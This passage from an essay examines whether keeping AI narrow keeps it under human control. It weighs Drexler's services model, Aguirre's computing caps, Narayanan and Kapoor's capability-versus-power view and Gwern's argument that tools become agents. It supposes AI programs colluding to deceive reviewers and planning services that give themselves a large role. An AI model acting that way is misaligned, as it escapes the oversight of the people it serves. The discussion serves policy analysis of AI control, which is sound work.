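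Fixed rules also help, because they don't depend on a reviewer happening to see the right case. A rule that blocks pregnant patients works from the first one onward, provided each patient knows she is pregnant and says so.

Testers can also deliberately look for rare cases. If the AI fails only on a skin condition that one patient in 1,000 has, the first 500 patients will probably not include one with it, but a tester could collect 50 photographs of the condition and find the fault in an afternoon. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A random sample that large would almost certainly include an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The value of this testing depends on whether the cases resembled Utah's patients and whether anyone checked the answers carefully. The state also has independent auditors who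 review decision records and try to break the safeguards.

Regulators also have to decide which cases to count together. In the renewal pilot, the company could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. The new rule requires more reviews, but its main advantage is that a good record with one group no longer counts as evidence about another. Fadul hopes to offer the acne service to patients from the age of 13 and sees promise for AI in radiology, but 500 good prescriptions for adults with mild acne would be limited evidence about teenagers and almost none about reading scans.

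## Whether keeping AI narrow would keep it safe

Nolla's AI is allowed to prescribe only a few creams, so its mistakes can do only limited harm. Some writers would extend this idea to AI as a whole. They reason that a machine could act against human interests on a large scale only if it had many abilities, including long-range planning, persuasion, programming and managing money. They conclude that if machines stay specialised and people supply the general intelligence, no machine will have that range of abilities, and people will keep control.

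This argument is about losing control of machines, a separate problem from the accidents in earlier sections. It combines the plausible claim that narrow machines could not take control with a second claim, that people will keep building narrow machines instead of general ones or that governments can make them do so. Most of the dispute is about the second claim.

### Drexler's services

The fullest version of this argument is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Researchers who worried about AI often imagined a single agent that would pursue its own goals and improve itself until it could do almost anything. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought people could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task.

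Translation is his main example, a task that ends once the text has been translated. A superb translation program might draw on a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but he saw no reason for it to use that knowledge for anything else. Its developers would train it to translate well and efficiently, and any other activity would waste computing time.

New demands would not require a general machine either, because existing services would help people design, train and test any new service they needed. Together the services would have general ability, but no single one would need every ability. Drexler therefore argued that nobody has a strong practical reason to put all those abilities into one agent.

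Developers could test each service separately, limit the information it receives, and have programs criticise one another's proposals. Drexler thought such programs were unlikely to join in deceiving people, because developers could give them different information and aims, and a single critic could expose the deception. But critics can miss a mistake without colluding. The image programs in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment tended to make the same errors.

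Drexler did not think services would remove the danger. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected people to build general agents eventually unless someone prevented it. He hoped that by then very capable services would help people keep such agents in check.

### Aguirre's proposal

Drexler expected practical incentives to favour bounded services. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, expects the opposite and wants governments to intervene. Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary*, which outlines his 2025 essay, defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the best people. He would bar systems with this combination. The examples below come from two of the essay's chapters, Keep The Future Human's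 *Engineering the future* and Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*:

| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding program | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | No | No | Yes |
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capable model that hardly acts by itself | No | Yes | Yes |
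| System he would bar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He considers systems with only one of these properties the easiest to manage. Those with two are more useful but need much more care.

The main barrier would be a limit on computing, which governments can measure more easily than intelligence. Aguirre suggests initially capping any model at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations in total and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second while it runs. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips, but the United States and China would both have to want them.

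Below the caps, a company whose system had all three properties would be liable for any harm the system did, even if the company had been careful. The company could avoid this strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough safety guarantees.

A computing cap would affect narrow systems much less than general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. The cap would therefore allow excellent scientific tools, but it would not stop dangerous narrow systems. He would rely on other rules for those, including limits on what developers may release to the public.

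Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so a very capable general model may be hard to keep passive. "Narrow" would also be hard to define in law. A company might call a programming system narrow because it only writes software, but software controls so much that the system would have a very wide reach.

The caps would also become harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improved, so the proposal would mainly provide a delay. Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to last only until machines no longer needed human help, and Aguirre would use the law to make it last longer.

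### Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI even as it becomes far more advanced, so they do not rely on it staying narrow. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A model might be capable of running a factory without having access to one. Many safety researchers try to ensure that even a very powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining that much power.

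As machines took over more tasks, people's work would shift towards specifying what they want and controlling how machines do it. Factory work changed in a similar way, from making things by hand to running production lines.

This division of labour needs people who can keep up with the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can, because they compare AI with people who use AI, and because they think there are only a few real tasks where human limits matter as much as they do in chess. They make useful, testable predictions, for example that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

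Experiments on human-AI teams found no synergy on average, which gives some reason to doubt that people could control narrow AI systems. But control does not always require better answers than the AI's. For example, a hospital director who cannot operate can still decide which operations a surgeon may perform.

A more serious gap is that Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The Patriot shootings were a military case, and armed forces have unusually strong reasons to value speed.

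### Would competition favour agents?

Companies may prefer general, autonomous systems because they are more useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic and a technical reason to expect this. A "tool" here is a system that gives answers for people to act on, and an "agent" is one that acts by itself.

The economic reason is that people usually want a result, and advice is only a step towards it. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. People also slow machines down. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a process takes, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed it up by a factor of at most

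1 / *h*.

A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay could at most double its speed. As the machine gets faster, staff account for a larger share of the delay, so the firm has more to gain from removing them.

The technical reason is that a system may learn better if it can act. Suppose a program must find the load at which a kind of beam breaks, on a scale of 1,000 steps. If it receives results for random loads, it needs about 1,000 of them to find the right step. If it can choose each load, it can halve the range each time and needs only ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which reached professional standard by learning to predict moves in human games and surpassed it by playing against itself.

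The technical argument is weaker than it looks. During training, AlphaGo acted only in practice games, and the finished program only chooses Go moves, which is why Aguirre counts it as a tool. A program can also choose which examples to learn from without access to anyone's bank account. Drexler's model separates developing a system from using it, so it allows a lot of freedom in training.

The economic argument is stronger, and developers have behaved as it predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Removing people does not always pay, as Baek and colleagues' stock-control experiment showed, though it may pay more often as models improve.

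Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close in 2025. This is weak evidence that the market rewards safety by itself, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Car crashes are also fairly easy to trace to the company responsible, while harm from a general-purpose agent might be much harder to trace.

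Their historical examples are better. Meatpackers, steamboat owners and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Aguirre also wants governments to act, but thinks they need agreements with one another because countries, like companies, are racing. If these examples are a good guide, limits on AI are possible despite competition, but narrow systems are unlikely to win without those limits.

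### Joining narrow services together

Even if every system on sale were narrow, someone could connect them. For example, four programs might separately search the web, write software, draft letters and make payments. None of them could organise a conference alone, but a fifth program that breaks a goal into steps and calls on the other four could attempt it.

Testing each service on its own would not show how the services behave together. Twenty services make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and their behaviour may also depend on the order in which they run.

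Drexler would not regard this as an objection, since he wanted services to add up to general ability. He argues that a collection of services need not behave as a single agent. Similarly, the shops in a town supply nearly everything people need without following a common plan. Aguirre also favours combining services to achieve general ability, if people can follow how the parts work together.

That reply works while people choose the goals and decide how to connect the services. It is much less convincing if a program coordinates them for weeks without review, because the narrow services then act together like an agent, and safety depends more on who controls the connections than on how narrow each service is. Drexler himself warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

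*Tools want to become agents* describes a related problem with planning services. If people ask such a service for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may give it a large role. A person would still have to approve the plan, but might do so simply because it was the best one.

### Does a person have to approve everything?

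Requiring a person to approve every action causes delays. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most settings the person would approve actions without properly reviewing them, or that less safe competitors would win.

Some methods of control don't require a person to approve every action. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring software can alert a person only when something looks wrong. Fixed rules can stop a system that crosses a limit, just as circuit breakers halt trading on stock exchanges. Engineers can make actions reversible, so that a late correction still helps.

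These methods save time, but they can miss unfamiliar cases and rare errors, so it makes sense to reserve human approval for irreversible actions.

Drexler replies that speed matters in tactics, such as guiding a missile, but much less in strategy. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and leaders can approve in advance how machines should respond to sudden events. He expects senior officials to insist on keeping their authority.

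They probably will, but they may not exercise much judgement. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan the options and make a quick gut choice. The consultants and dermatologists in earlier sections often accepted bad advice even without such pressure. If one system produces all the options, they may also all rest on the same mistake.

### Danger within a single field

Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do, but not the amount. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American financial firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, although the software could only trade. Gwern uses the case to show how hard it is for people to stop a very fast system that fails before the losses mount.

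People can also misuse a narrow system deliberately. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a drug-discovery program proposed thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours when they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Human control of such a program does not prevent harm if the people in control intend it.

Drexler and Aguirre both accept that misuse is a risk. Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill someone, but we know roughly how to manage the danger. The comparison is a fair reply to the worry about losing control, though ordinary safety rules would still have to manage much of the risk from tools.

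Narrowness can even cause accidents. Experts avoid disastrous mistakes, so records of their work contain few of them. Gwern notes that a system trained on such records may behave very stupidly outside its routine. Drexler gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A driving program trained only on roads might fail to predict what the child would do. A rule that limited machines to knowledge of their task could therefore reduce the risk that people lose control of them but cause more crashes.

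### Now that general-purpose agents are on sale

In 2019 Drexler could present his account of AI services as partly a description of the AI then in use. In late 2026 the leading developers sell general-purpose models as agents. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He may still be right about driving, but one model can now hold a conversation, write software and solve open problems in physics.

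*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) claims that the most competent systems in any field are now general. That is an exaggeration, since AlphaFold and the mammogram programs are specialised, but it seems true of programming and much office work.

The same paper examines why it is hard to make strong narrow systems. Some specialised skills build on others, so a network may need broad training to learn them. A network also does not store each skill in a separate place, so engineers cannot neatly remove unwanted ones. The paper tentatively finds that trimming a general network works better than training a small one from scratch. The trimmed network might be safer to use, but someone would have to build the general one first.

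Companies already sell AI systems that are not narrow, so the case for narrow AI now depends on restricting those products rather than on a forecast that AI will stay narrow. Aguirre proposed restrictions from the start, so this hardly affects the logic of his argument, but it makes the restrictions politically harder to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument never required AI to be narrow, but it does require organisations to use the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor list, even when those controls cost money.

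### A narrow task for a general model

An organisation can also give a general model a narrow task. Drexler anticipated this when he argued that a bounded task does not require bounded knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege, the computer security principle of giving each user or program only the access its job requires.

Suppose a hospital lets a language model summarise a patient's file before a radiologist reads the scan. The model may open that one file and write a draft. It has no access to email, prescriptions or other patients. In daily use it might look much like a single-purpose program, but its limits work differently:

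| | Mammogram program | Language model that may only summarise files |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Score mammograms | Many things the hospital has never tested |
| What keeps it to its task | Its lack of other abilities | Access controls that the hospital maintains |
| If someone gives it more access | Little changes | It can take on other work at once |
| If a case is unusual | It gives a score as usual | It may point this out, or may write a plausible mistake |

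*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses "narrow" in another sense, for systems that people have to adapt when circumstances change. By this definition, most general-purpose models are still narrow, however capable they are. The definition may be useful for classifying systems, but a system's being narrow in this sense is little evidence that people can control it, because it can still have the wide range of abilities that worries Aguirre.

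Limits on permissions can cap some kinds of harm even if nobody understands the model. Suppose a shop's payment system blocks its AI agent from refunding more than $2,000 a day, and the agent cannot change that limit. The shop then cannot lose more than $2,000 a day through the agent's refunds, however capable or error-prone the agent is. This is a firmer guarantee than any estimate of the model's accuracy.

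Such a cap is much harder to set when the model gives advice, because a misleading summary can do harm even if the model stays within its permissions. Gwern makes a similar point about route-finding programs, which don't control cars but change traffic because so many drivers follow their directions. The hospital would still have to test the summaries and set conditions for their use.

Permissions also tend to grow. A hospital that is happy with the summaries may let the model request missing records, and then let it book follow-up scans, because each step saves staff time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, and warn that this makes the work harder to follow and control.

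A hospital would normally have to buy or build something new to add a task to a single-purpose program, and it could review the risks at that point. With a general model, an administrator may only need to change a setting. The hospital should therefore treat each new permission like a new device, with its own tests and a named person responsible for it.
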